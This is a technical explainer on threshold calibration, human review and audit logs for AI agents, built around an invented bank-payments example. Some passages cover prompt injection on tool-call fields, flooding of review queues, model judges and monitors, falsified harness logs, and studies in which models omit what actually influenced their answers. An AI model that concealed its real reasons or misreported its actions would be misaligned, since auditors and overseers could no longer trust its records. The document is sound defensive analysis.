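With 199 invoices and a limit of 5%, the condition is (W(t) + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, so the threshold can allow at most nine wrong payments. Suppose the bank tries thresholds in steps of 0.01 and finds four wrong payments at 0.95, nine at 0.92 and ten at 0.91 (the counts are invented). It picks 0.92, so the invoice at 0.93 is paid.

The added 1 counts the next invoice as a mistake. If the bank knew the outcomes of all 200 invoices, the other 199 and the next one, it could choose the lowest threshold with at most ten wrong payments. The next invoice is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance that it is one of those wrong payments is at most 5%. The bank doesn't know the next outcome, so it assumes it will be a mistake. This gives a threshold at least as high, and a higher threshold can turn wrong payments into escalations but can't add any wrong payments.

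This argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new case is as likely as any old one to appear in any position in the shuffled set. In practice, new invoices must resemble the calibration invoices. The bank also needs enough calibration invoices. With 199 invoices and no errors, the left side of the formula is still 1/200, so the bank can't certify a limit below 0.5%.

The formula can also limit the money lost instead of the number of mistakes. The added 1 then becomes the largest possible loss. If that is €10,000, this term alone adds €10,000/200 = €50 per invoice, and guaranteeing an average loss of at most €5 would take at least 1,999 invoices.

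The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images with a limit of 10% on the share of tumour pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, and the bank will have only one calibration set.

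### All cases or completed cases?

The 5% limit applies to wrong actions as a share of all cases, including those the agent escalates. Suppose the agent paid 40 of the 199 calibration invoices and got nine wrong. The bank would be within its limit even though 22.5% of the payments were wrong.

In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) call the first quantity marginal deployment risk and the second selective deployment risk. They recommend using marginal risk when there is a fixed limit on total errors, and selective risk when every case the system completes should be low-risk. The two are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that a limit of 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of "autonomous actions", but their formula limits them to 1% of all proposed actions. At 90% coverage the difference is small, but at 20% coverage the formula allows up to 5%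 of autonomous actions to be harmful.

The standard method can't be applied directly to selective risk, because it requires a loss that never increases when the threshold rises, and selective risk can. If the agent pays ten invoices and gets one wrong, its selective risk is 10%. If a higher threshold makes it escalate one of the nine correct payments, the risk rises to about 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss doesn't meet this requirement, the actual risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

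Other methods do cover selective risk. One is COIN, which, according to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), uses an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers. Such bounds need a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a threshold fixed in advance keeps selective risk below 1%, the bank would need 299 completed cases without an error. If it used the same data to choose the best of many thresholds, it would also need to correct for that choice. A high AUROC is no substitute for such a bound. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ranking errors well does not by itself certify the error rate among accepted answers.

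### Results on agents

In the last row of the phone-agent table, Feng and colleagues used conformal risk control to limit harmful actions to 5% of all proposed actions. The method chose a maximum risk score of 0.952, which gave 90.0% coverage and 2.4% harm. In a separate test of the component that handles rejected actions, the same maximum gave 93.3% coverage and 5.7% harm, which is over the limit. The guarantee is about averages, so one overshoot doesn't contradict it, but it does suggest recalibrating whenever part of the system changes. On a public benchmark, MobileRisk, the system flagged 53.9% of the safe cases, so the high coverage doesn't carry over to every kind of task.

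The phone gate calibrates on single actions. But as Lin and colleagues note, an agent's earlier decisions change which situations it meets later, so the exchangeability assumption is hard to maintain. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, treat each whole run as one case. They combine the risk scores S₁, S₂, … of its steps into

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…

and calibrate a threshold on S. S is not a true probability, but calibration needs only a score. The bank would need 199 past runs for this, not 199 past steps.

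They tested the method on a scripted question-answering pipeline that retrieves a passage, answers from it and checks the support. They set a limit of 8% and then made retrieval harder than during calibration. A threshold on the final answer's score let through 12.2% failed runs, against 1.0% for the threshold on the whole run. A wrong passage can produce a confident answer, so the final score missed many failures that began earlier. The two methods intervened on 58.8% and 58.1% of runs, respectively. A simpler whole-run version with no adjustment for the harder retrieval also let through 1.0%, while intervening on only 55.0% of runs.

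Even a limit on whole actions can miss the errors that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual fields of a tool call under prompt injection. Destination fields, which specify where something goes, such as an account or a recipient, made up about 12% of all fields. If every error falls in those fields, an overall limit of 1% allows an error rate of about 8% in them (1%/0.12). On one benchmark, a single limit of 10% kept the overall error rate to 2.9% but let through every attacked destination field.

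Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold and limit for each type of field. With a 1% limit on destinations, the error rate for that field stayed between 0.0% and 0.3% across six models. But utility on harmless work was only 9.4% to 14.9%, compared with up to 43.0% for some methods that broke the limit. These results relied on a risk score that used the attacker's text, which a real gate can't do. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with other high-risk fields because there were too few to calibrate separately, at most 22 examples per test. For the bank, checking that the account number exactly matches the vendor record looks like a better control than a threshold.

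### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose the bank's agent wrongly pays 2% of domestic invoices and 20% of foreign ones. If 10% of the invoices are foreign, wrong payments make up 3.8% of all cases, within the 5% limit. If the foreign share grows to 30%, the rate rises to 7.4%, even though the agent and the threshold are the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) simulated a moderate change of this kind with a 10% error limit. With a single threshold for all questions, the error rate exceeded the limit for at least one group in 47% of trials.

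The bank could set a separate threshold for foreign invoices. It could also reweight its calibration set, as Feng and colleagues propose for phone apps, by the ratio of each group's new share to its old share. A foreign invoice would then have a weight of 3 and a domestic one about 0.78. Reweighting reduces precision, which Opoku and Banahene measure with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each case's weight. With 180 domestic and 20 foreign invoices, the effective sample size falls from 200 to about 138.

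Reweighting corrects for a new mix of familiar cases, but not for a new kind of case, such as a type of invoice the agent has never seen. Opoku and Banahene derive a bound for more general changes, with an added margin that grows as current runs differ more from the calibration runs. In their own test, the median margin after the change was 0.675, on a scale where 1 means every run fails, while the actual failure rate was 0.3%. They present the margin as a warning signal, and it is too wide to serve as a guarantee.

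Yu and colleagues show that a threshold can fail badly on unfamiliar cases. They applied their model, trained on one river, to ten other measuring stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. The ordinary confidence rule still sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. A separate check compared the new measurements with the training data and flagged every day at every station as unfamiliar, so all of them went to a person. Full review is a lot of work, but it is a sensible default until someone has collected local data.

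### Thresholds that adjust during operation

Another method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the threshold slightly after each result. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.02, each miss tightens the threshold by 0.018 on the method's internal scale, and each success loosens it by 0.002. These adjustments cancel out when one case in ten is a miss.

*Green SARC* (2026) tested this on a gate that limits what agents spend by predicting an upper bound on cost, which was supposed to hold 90% of the time. After a switch from short conversations to long ones, a fixed bound held 98.8% of the time, so the gate rejected work unnecessarily. The adaptive bound returned to 90.0%.

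A spending gate receives the true cost almost at once, but a bank may not discover a wrong payment until a supplier complains weeks later, if it discovers it at all. The reviewer checks only the escalated invoices, not the ones the agent paid, which is where the missed errors are. The bank would have to audit a random sample of completed payments to keep any adaptive threshold supplied with data.

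The audits could also supply data for an alarm described by Opoku and Banahene. It keeps a running score, which it multiplies by a factor above 1 when the observed risk is well over the limit and by a smaller factor otherwise. If the true risk is within the limit, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Staff can therefore check the score after every audit without the extra false alarms that come from repeating an ordinary statistical test.

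Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, go further and let the system choose its own thresholds by trial and error. These thresholds apply to how far an agent's recent outcomes and tool calls have drifted from their usual pattern, and not to its confidence in one answer. The system has seven or eight candidate thresholds and picks the one with the highest value of

Q(a) + √2 · √(ln W / W(a))

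Here Q(a) is the average reward that threshold a has earned, W(a) is how often the system has used it, and W is the sum of W(a) over all thresholds. The second term favours thresholds with little data. Old results lose half their weight about every 693 rounds, so the choice of threshold can change when conditions change.

The rewards determine what the system learns. It gains 1.5 points for a correct block and 0.5 for a correct approval, and loses 1 point for a missed anomaly and 2 for a false block. Marín and Chaudhary say they prefer false alarms to missed violations, but these rewards penalize false alarms more heavily. Blocking earns more than allowing only when an anomaly is more likely than not. Under the cost rule, by contrast, the bank would escalate a payment at a 1% chance of error if the error would cost €2,000. The bank would need to set its own rewards before using such a system.

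A component called the Autopilot may tighten thresholds but never loosen them, so an attacker can't trick it into relaxing the gate. However, a mistaken tightening stays in place until an operator reverses it. If the rewards or the choice of threshold become unstable, a kill switch restores conservative fixed thresholds. Marín and Chaudhary analyze two attack scenarios theoretically but leave measurements of error rates to later work. They acknowledge that their mathematical guarantee for the threshold choice assumes immediate feedback, while fraud investigations can take months.

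## What happens when a gate hands a case to a person?

If a wrong payment would cost €2,000, the €8,400 invoice falls short of the 0.99 threshold and goes to a reviewer. The threshold formula accounts for the reviewer only through the cost of a review and the share of errors the reviewer misses. Both depend on how the bank organises the review and how many other cases are waiting.

### From trigger to decision

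An escalation can be triggered by a low confidence score, a rule that requires approval for certain payments, an "unclear" result from a compliance module, or repeated blocks. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a model judge checks the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent resumes asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

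The harness saves the proposed call without running it, but the rest of the job can often continue. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) describes a system that sets up accounts for new employees. When a case needs approval, the system holds the sensitive tasks until a person signs off.

What the reviewer sees matters a lot. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens. The plainest would tell the bank's reviewer only that the agent has asked to use the payment tool. The second adds the call's arguments, here the amount, payee and account number. The third adds the policy and a log of earlier events, where a reviewer who read far enough could find that the account number changed yesterday. The fourth has the same facts as the third but organises them around the consequence, which here is that the payment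 would be the first to an account number that arrived by email.

A person reviewing a command may not be able to tell from its text what it does. *Tether* avoids this problem by observing side effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them.

The reviewer should be able to approve the payment, reject it, correct a field, ask for more information or pass the case to someone more senior. For a suspicious account number, the most useful option is probably to phone the supplier on a number the bank already had. If the reviewer corrects a field, the corrected tool call should go through all the gates again.

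The reviewer also needs a deadline. The bank might allow four hours for an ordinary invoice, then pass it to a second reviewer, and cancel the proposed payment if that person doesn't answer either. If silence counted as approval, a thief could get a fake invoice paid by sending it on a Friday evening, when reviewers are likely to be away. The bank needs to choose a default for each type of action, though, because refusing is sometimes the riskier choice. If an agent proposes to freeze an account that someone is emptying, every minute of waiting costs money.

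The harness should run the rule gates again just before it pays, because a colleague may have paid the same invoice during those four hours.

### Approval and monitoring

Unlike approval, monitoring lets the agent act while a person watches and can stop or reverse its actions. People often call approval "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop".

If the person responsible is away, a payment that needs approval waits, but one that is only monitored goes through. Monitoring therefore suits actions that someone can still undo when they notice a problem. If a bank collects its supplier payments and sends them all at 5 p.m., a monitor has until then to remove one. An instant euro transfer arrives within ten seconds, so any check has to happen before it is sent.

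Monitoring is also a harder job, because the monitor has to spot problems that no gate has pointed out.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Approval fatigue, by contrast, comes from the number of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term to mean that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

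Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A careful user would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read some requests closely, although they may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's model judge blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The judge missed only six of the 143 commands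 that testers refused, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so engineers on a live system would probably be more careful. Neither point explains the decline over a session as easily, and a similar decline may affect a bank's reviewers, who also work long sessions.

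Some users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 incident reports involved automatic approval.

Professionals also accept wrong advice in their own field. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong answer this often:

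| What the radiologist saw | Same wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 30.6% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason (first one counted) | 80.0% |

Seeing a list of alternatives seems to have made people think less hard. The comparison between formats is rough, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always on the same ones. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate overall than those who worked alone, so advice that sometimes misleads can still help on balance.

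Handing a case to a person doesn't always help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, with advice from an AI system that was not a language model. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led experts to move their estimate from one side of 25% to the other. They moved from the wrong side to the right one in 29 cases and from the right side to the wrong one in 38. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

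Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A bank's reviewers would develop the same kind of trust if nearly every invoice they saw was fine.

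### What makes reviewers more careful

Warnings can help if they are specific to the case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three models from different developers. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the effect could be small. The ratings will also mislead physicians if all three models make the same mistake.

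*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before seeing it. The bank could show the reviewer the invoice and the open orders, ask which order matches, and only then reveal the agent's choice. This takes longer, so it may be worth doing only for large payments.

Rejecting a suggestion should also take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. If the bank's reviewers can approve with one click but must fill in a form to reject, more wrong payments will go through.

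### The review queue

Suppose the bank's agents handle 10,000 cases a day and escalate 5% of them, and each review takes six minutes. Reviewing those 500 cases takes 50 hours a day. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful checking a day, the bank needs nine reviewers.

Nine reviewers are barely enough. If cases arrive at random over those six hours and review times vary widely, standard queueing formulas give a mean wait of about seven minutes. A tenth reviewer would cut that to under two minutes. If the escalation rate rose from 5% to 6%, nine reviewers would fall behind by 60 cases every day.

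Escalating more cases can reduce the number of errors caught. Suppose the 500 most doubtful cases contain 25 errors and the reviewers catch 80% of them, or 20. The bank then lowers its tolerance for risk and escalates 1,000 cases, which contain 30 errors. The same nine people now have just over three minutes per case, and if their catch rate drops to 40%, they catch only 12. (The error counts and catch rates are invented.) *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this as an inverted U, in which escalating more cases helps up to a point and then does harm.

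An attacker can exploit the same limit by flooding the reviewer with cases, an attack Turan also models. At the bank, a thief might submit hundreds of odd but harmless invoices before sending the forged one. A cap on open escalations per supplier would help, as long as invoices over the cap are held and not paid.

### Learning to defer

A single threshold assumes that reviewers are equally good at every kind of case. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that drop this assumption and estimate, for each case, how likely the agent and the reviewer are to be wrong. Let e_A(x) be the agent's chance of error on case x and e_R(x) the reviewer's. With C as the cost of an error and c as the cost of a review, the case should go to the reviewer when

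e_A(x) · C > c + e_R(x) · C, or equivalently e_A(x) − e_R(x) > c/C

With a €20 review and a €2,000 error, the agent's chance of error must exceed the reviewer's by more than one percentage point. Here are two invoices on which the agent is equally confident (the figures are invented):

| Invoice | Agent's error | Reviewer's error | Expected cost if agent decides | Expected cost if reviewer decides |
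| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smudged order number | 7% | 2% | €140 | €60 |
| Written in Polish | 7% | 9% | €140 | €200 |

A threshold of 0.99 would escalate both invoices. Learning to defer escalates the first and leaves the second with the agent, unless the bank has someone who reads Polish. If that person's chance of error is 1%, sending them the invoice costs €40 on average, which is the best option.

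The reviewer's error rate, e_R(x), is hard to estimate. The bank needs past reviews whose true outcome it later discovered, and it has reviews only for the kinds of case it used to escalate. The error rate also changes with tiredness and workload. Turan cites two earlier systems that address this, FALCON for fatigue and DeCCaF for limits on workload. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer is also more likely to repeat its mistake, which is called automation bias, so the bank should measure error rates on the same screen that reviewers use for real cases.

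### A minimum that the model cannot lower

Learning to defer could conclude that a person adds nothing to some class of payments, even if the bank's policy says that a person must approve them. Pacella and colleagues propose a *policy-derived floor* for such cases. The levels of review are put in order, ordinary code works out the minimum that policy requires, and the system applies

final level = max(level the model proposes, level policy requires)

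The model's output can require more review than the policy does, but never less. If several rules apply, the strictest sets the minimum. If the model's output is invalid, the system uses a fixed rule that meets the same minimum.

The study, published in the journal *Algorithms*, used 166 synthetic profiles that a contact-centre company had built to resemble its own new employees. The three levels were "standard", "enhanced" and "human approval required". Policy required human approval for the 43 profiles that combined high data access with a managerial role or contractor status. Two small models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, chose a level for each profile with and without the floor.

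| | Sent for approval, of the 43 that required it | Sent for approval, of the other 123 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, no floor | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, no floor | 43 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 with floor | 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 with floor | 43 | 8 |

Qwen2.5 chose "enhanced" for all 43 sensitive profiles, which marked them as risky but was one level below the approval they needed. Its accuracy on whether a profile needed approval was still 74%, because most profiles didn't.

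The perfect results with the floor were guaranteed, since the floor and the correct answers came from the same policy. Pacella and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on how the models behaved without the floor. But the models were not given the policy, so their failure to apply it is not surprising. A fairer test would have put the policy in the prompt. In one run with the floor, the system raised Qwen2.5's choice on 143 of the 166 profiles, so the model added very little to this decision. A fixed rule alone also got all 166 approval decisions right.

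Pacella and colleagues state other limits too. They tested one process at one company, with two models. The guarantee assumes that the input fields are correct and the policy is sound, and it doesn't cover prompt injection or misuse of tools later in the job. The floor also can't reduce unnecessary reviews, because it never lowers a level. Llama's fall from ten to eight must therefore have come from variation between runs.

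Even so, a floor is easy to add and suits the bank well. For example, the bank could require a person to review any payment to an account number that changed in the last week, even when the agent's confidence is 0.999.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For some systems, human oversight is a legal duty. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably fall outside it. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its context. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

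- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so monitoring can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

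Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises an earlier trial in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those who received recommendations with planted errors still scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones. A bank that trains its reviewers and then gives each 60 cases a day may satisfy the wording of Article 14 without getting much protection.

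### Should there be a person in the loop at all?

Some financial officials doubt that a human in the loop is enough. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, considered retaining overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. In June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, told a central banking conference that relying on a person for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated ways of governing agents may be needed. Members of the Bank's AI Consortium, a group of outside experts, had already said in February that human-in-the-loop oversight may come under strain as firms adopt agents, according to the Bank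 of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

The queue example supports Breeden's point, since reviewing all 10,000 cases would take 1,000 hours a day. Even with enough reviewers, someone who checks invoices one at a time can't see that the agent's error rate on foreign invoices has doubled since a software update. Somebody has to be responsible for the whole process and watch figures like that.

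Individual review can still be useful. The consortium's June minutes list a human in the loop, adversarial testing and auditable records among the features that can make generative AI more explainable and transparent. Despite its own experiment, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from doctors who check draft notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who used that draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in.

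Review probably works best when the reviewer has, or can get, information that the agent lacks. Someone who knows how the patient was treated can easily catch a false entry about a splint, but the testers in Anthropic's study had only the text of a command. A bank employee who only rereads the forged invoice will probably agree with the agent, but could discover that the account number is false by phoning the supplier.

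The bank can find out which kind of review it has by adding a few forged invoices to the queue each week, with payment blocked, and counting how many the reviewers approve. The share they approve directly estimates the miss rate in the threshold formula. If reviewers catch only one forgery in seven, the bank should change the review before it sends them more cases.

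## Do gates make an agent's decisions auditable?

Suppose the reviewer phones the supplier, confirms the account number and approves the €8,400 payment. Six months later, an auditor asks why the bank paid it. The bank can answer if its gates recorded what they checked and what they found. That record explains the gates' verdicts, but not why the agent proposed the payment. It may also be incomplete or false if only the agent's own software writes it.

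### What the record contains

To reconstruct the decision, the auditor needs the proposed action, the data each gate read, the version of the rules, each verdict with its reason, any approval, and the result. For the invoice, the record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Part | Entry | Writer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed action, 09:15 | Pay €8,400 to supplier 417, account ending 3307, for invoice 5521 | Harness |
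| Data read | Invoice 5521 not among paid invoices; no match on the sanctions list of 2 November; account equals vendor record; score of 0.93 for a match with order 1182 | Gates |
| Versions | Payment policy 14; matching model 3.2 | Gates |
| Verdicts and reasons | Limit: allow (8,400 ≤ 10,000). Repeat: allow. Sanctions: allow. Account: allow. Match: escalate (0.93 < 0.99) | Gates |
| Approval, 11:42 | Reviewer 28 approved €8,400 to the account ending 3307 after phoning the supplier | Approval system |
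| Second check, 11:43 | All rule gates: allow | Gates |
| Result, 11:43 | Paid, transfer 90177 | Payment system |

The record lists the gates that allowed the payment as well as the one that escalated it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed instructions, likewise logs the outcome of every condition it evaluates and the exact versions of the instructions that applied. The invoice can stay in the bank's document store. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that records point to such content with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If anyone edits the invoice later, its hash will no longer match the one in the record.

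The approval for a payment should name the amount and the account. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which an agent emails a document to a journalist after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's log shows the click, but the separate server that issues permissions has no permission for that recipient and document, so the email broke the firm's policy. Similarly, an entry that said only "approved by reviewer 28" would not show whether she approved this payment or an earlier version with a different account number.

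The result of a payment has to come from the payment system, because the payment can still fail after the gate allows it. *Faramesh* (2026), another control layer for agents, keeps a log of authorisation decisions that deliberately leaves out their side effects, so an auditor would need a second log to find out whether the money moved.

### Replaying a decision

Replay means running the gates again on the stored inputs to see whether they return the stored verdicts. A rule gate should always pass this test if the auditor uses the original inputs and rules. If the auditor replayed the repeat rule against today's database, the rule would reject the payment, because invoice 5521 is now on the list of paid invoices. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues store a hash of the whole policy set with each decision, so that an auditor can confirm which version applied.

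Models are harder to replay. The matching model might return 0.91 the second time, and the provider may have withdrawn that version by the time the auditor asks. The auditor can still replay the comparison with the threshold if the bank stored the score. The bank should also store a model judge's full prompt and reply, and treat any second run as a new verdict, because even a judge whose repeated verdicts match 98.2% of the time will sometimes reverse one on replay.

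### Tamper-evident logs

A record is weak evidence if the bank's staff could have edited it before the audit. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which every entry carries a hash that depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, ∥ joins the two, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If someone changes the amount in entry 500 from €8,400 to €840, the stored hash h₅₀₀ no longer matches the content. If they recompute h₅₀₀, h₅₀₁ is wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting an entry from the middle also breaks the chain.

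Someone with full control of the log can change an entry and recompute every hash after it, and the chain will still look intact. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation service for agents, therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to an outside store that nobody can overwrite. If the bank sends its auditor the latest hash every evening, it can't rewrite yesterday's entries without producing a different hash from the one the auditor holds. Entries added since the last hash was sent can still be changed without detection, so the bank may want to send hashes more often.

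Some laws require the bank to erase personal data, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody may edit. *aiAuthZ* computes its chain from hashes of the sensitive content and keeps the encrypted content in separate columns. Operators can wipe those columns when the retention period ends, and the auditor can still verify the chain. The auditor can then confirm that the gate made a decision and what it was, but can no longer replay it. The bank should therefore keep the content for as long as it expects to defend the decision.

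### Who writes the log

A hash chain protects entries from later changes, but it can't show that they were true when the software wrote them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the harness of a coding agent falsify its own record. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28. The team also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the record.

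Records can be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records had this or a similar gap but looked complete.

Reading the record more carefully doesn't do much to reveal alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records, after filtering out changes that were easy to spot. The model that best distinguished altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. Comparing the record with a second log, which captured the traffic between the harness and the model from outside the harness, exposed 64 of 66 alterations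 with no false alarms on 84 clean records.

The bank's payment system is already a second writer, because it keeps its own log. Staff can compare that log with the gate's. A payment with no gate entry means something bypassed the gate or the gate's log lost an entry. A gate entry with no payment means the payment failed or the entry is false. Zhao describes a mail server that shows four emails from an agent's account while the agent's signed log shows three. Nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because people also use that account. To avoid this ambiguity, the bank should give its agent a separate account.

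If the gate runs inside the harness, a faulty harness can record the gate's verdicts incorrectly. A separate rule engine that writes its own log avoids this.

### The rule that fired and the model's explanation

If the bank's limit blocks a €12,000 payment, the recorded reason is "12,000 > 10,000". The code evaluated that condition, so it is the actual cause of the block. The agent may also write a rationale, such as "I propose this payment because the invoice matches the order and the supplier is established". A model generated that text, and other factors may have actually influenced its proposal.

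*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, tested whether models can identify what influenced their decisions. Models matched 100 invented clients with financial advisors and named the three client details that had influenced each choice most. The researchers then changed one detail at a time to see how often the recommendation changed. In 57.6% of the answers, an unnamed detail affected the choice more than at least one of the three named ones. When the models rated risky prompts instead, the figure was 25.8%, perhaps partly because each prompt contained only three or four risk factors to choose from. The explanations were somewhat informative, since the details named first tended to matter more, but the correlation was only 0.35 for advisors and 0.43 for prompts.

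The study covered eight set-ups of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, four of which were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning. In a related test that kept one detail and hid the rest, more reasoning reduced the share of GPT-5.4's advisor answers that left out a stronger detail, from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at the highest level. That is still too high for an auditor who wants to know why a client got a particular advisor.

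Some models mention an influence while they reason and then leave it out of the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, Young searched for words related to the hint:

| Hint words appear in | Share of cases |
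| --- | --- |
| The reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| The reasoning only | 55.4% |
| The answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share in the second row ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Keyword matching is crude because a model might mention a hint in order to reject it. Some of these models would also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. But a bank that stores only the final answer would clearly lose a lot of information. It should also store the reasoning if the provider reveals it, although in about one case in eight the hint appeared in neither the reasoning nor the answer.

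*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) offers some evidence in the other direction. It studied agents that play poker and found that DeepSeek-Reasoner departed from its stated decision in only 1.4% of 1,261 cases. But an auditor usually wants to know what led to a decision, and the same agents often worked from poor estimates of their chances. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether its models' written reasoning is faithful, so the question remains open for their models.

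The bank can keep the agent's rationale, which may help an investigator, but should label it as the agent's statement and store it apart from the gates' reasons. It should store a model judge's explanation with the agent's rationale because, although the judge's verdict blocked or allowed the payment, both the explanation and the rationale are generated text.

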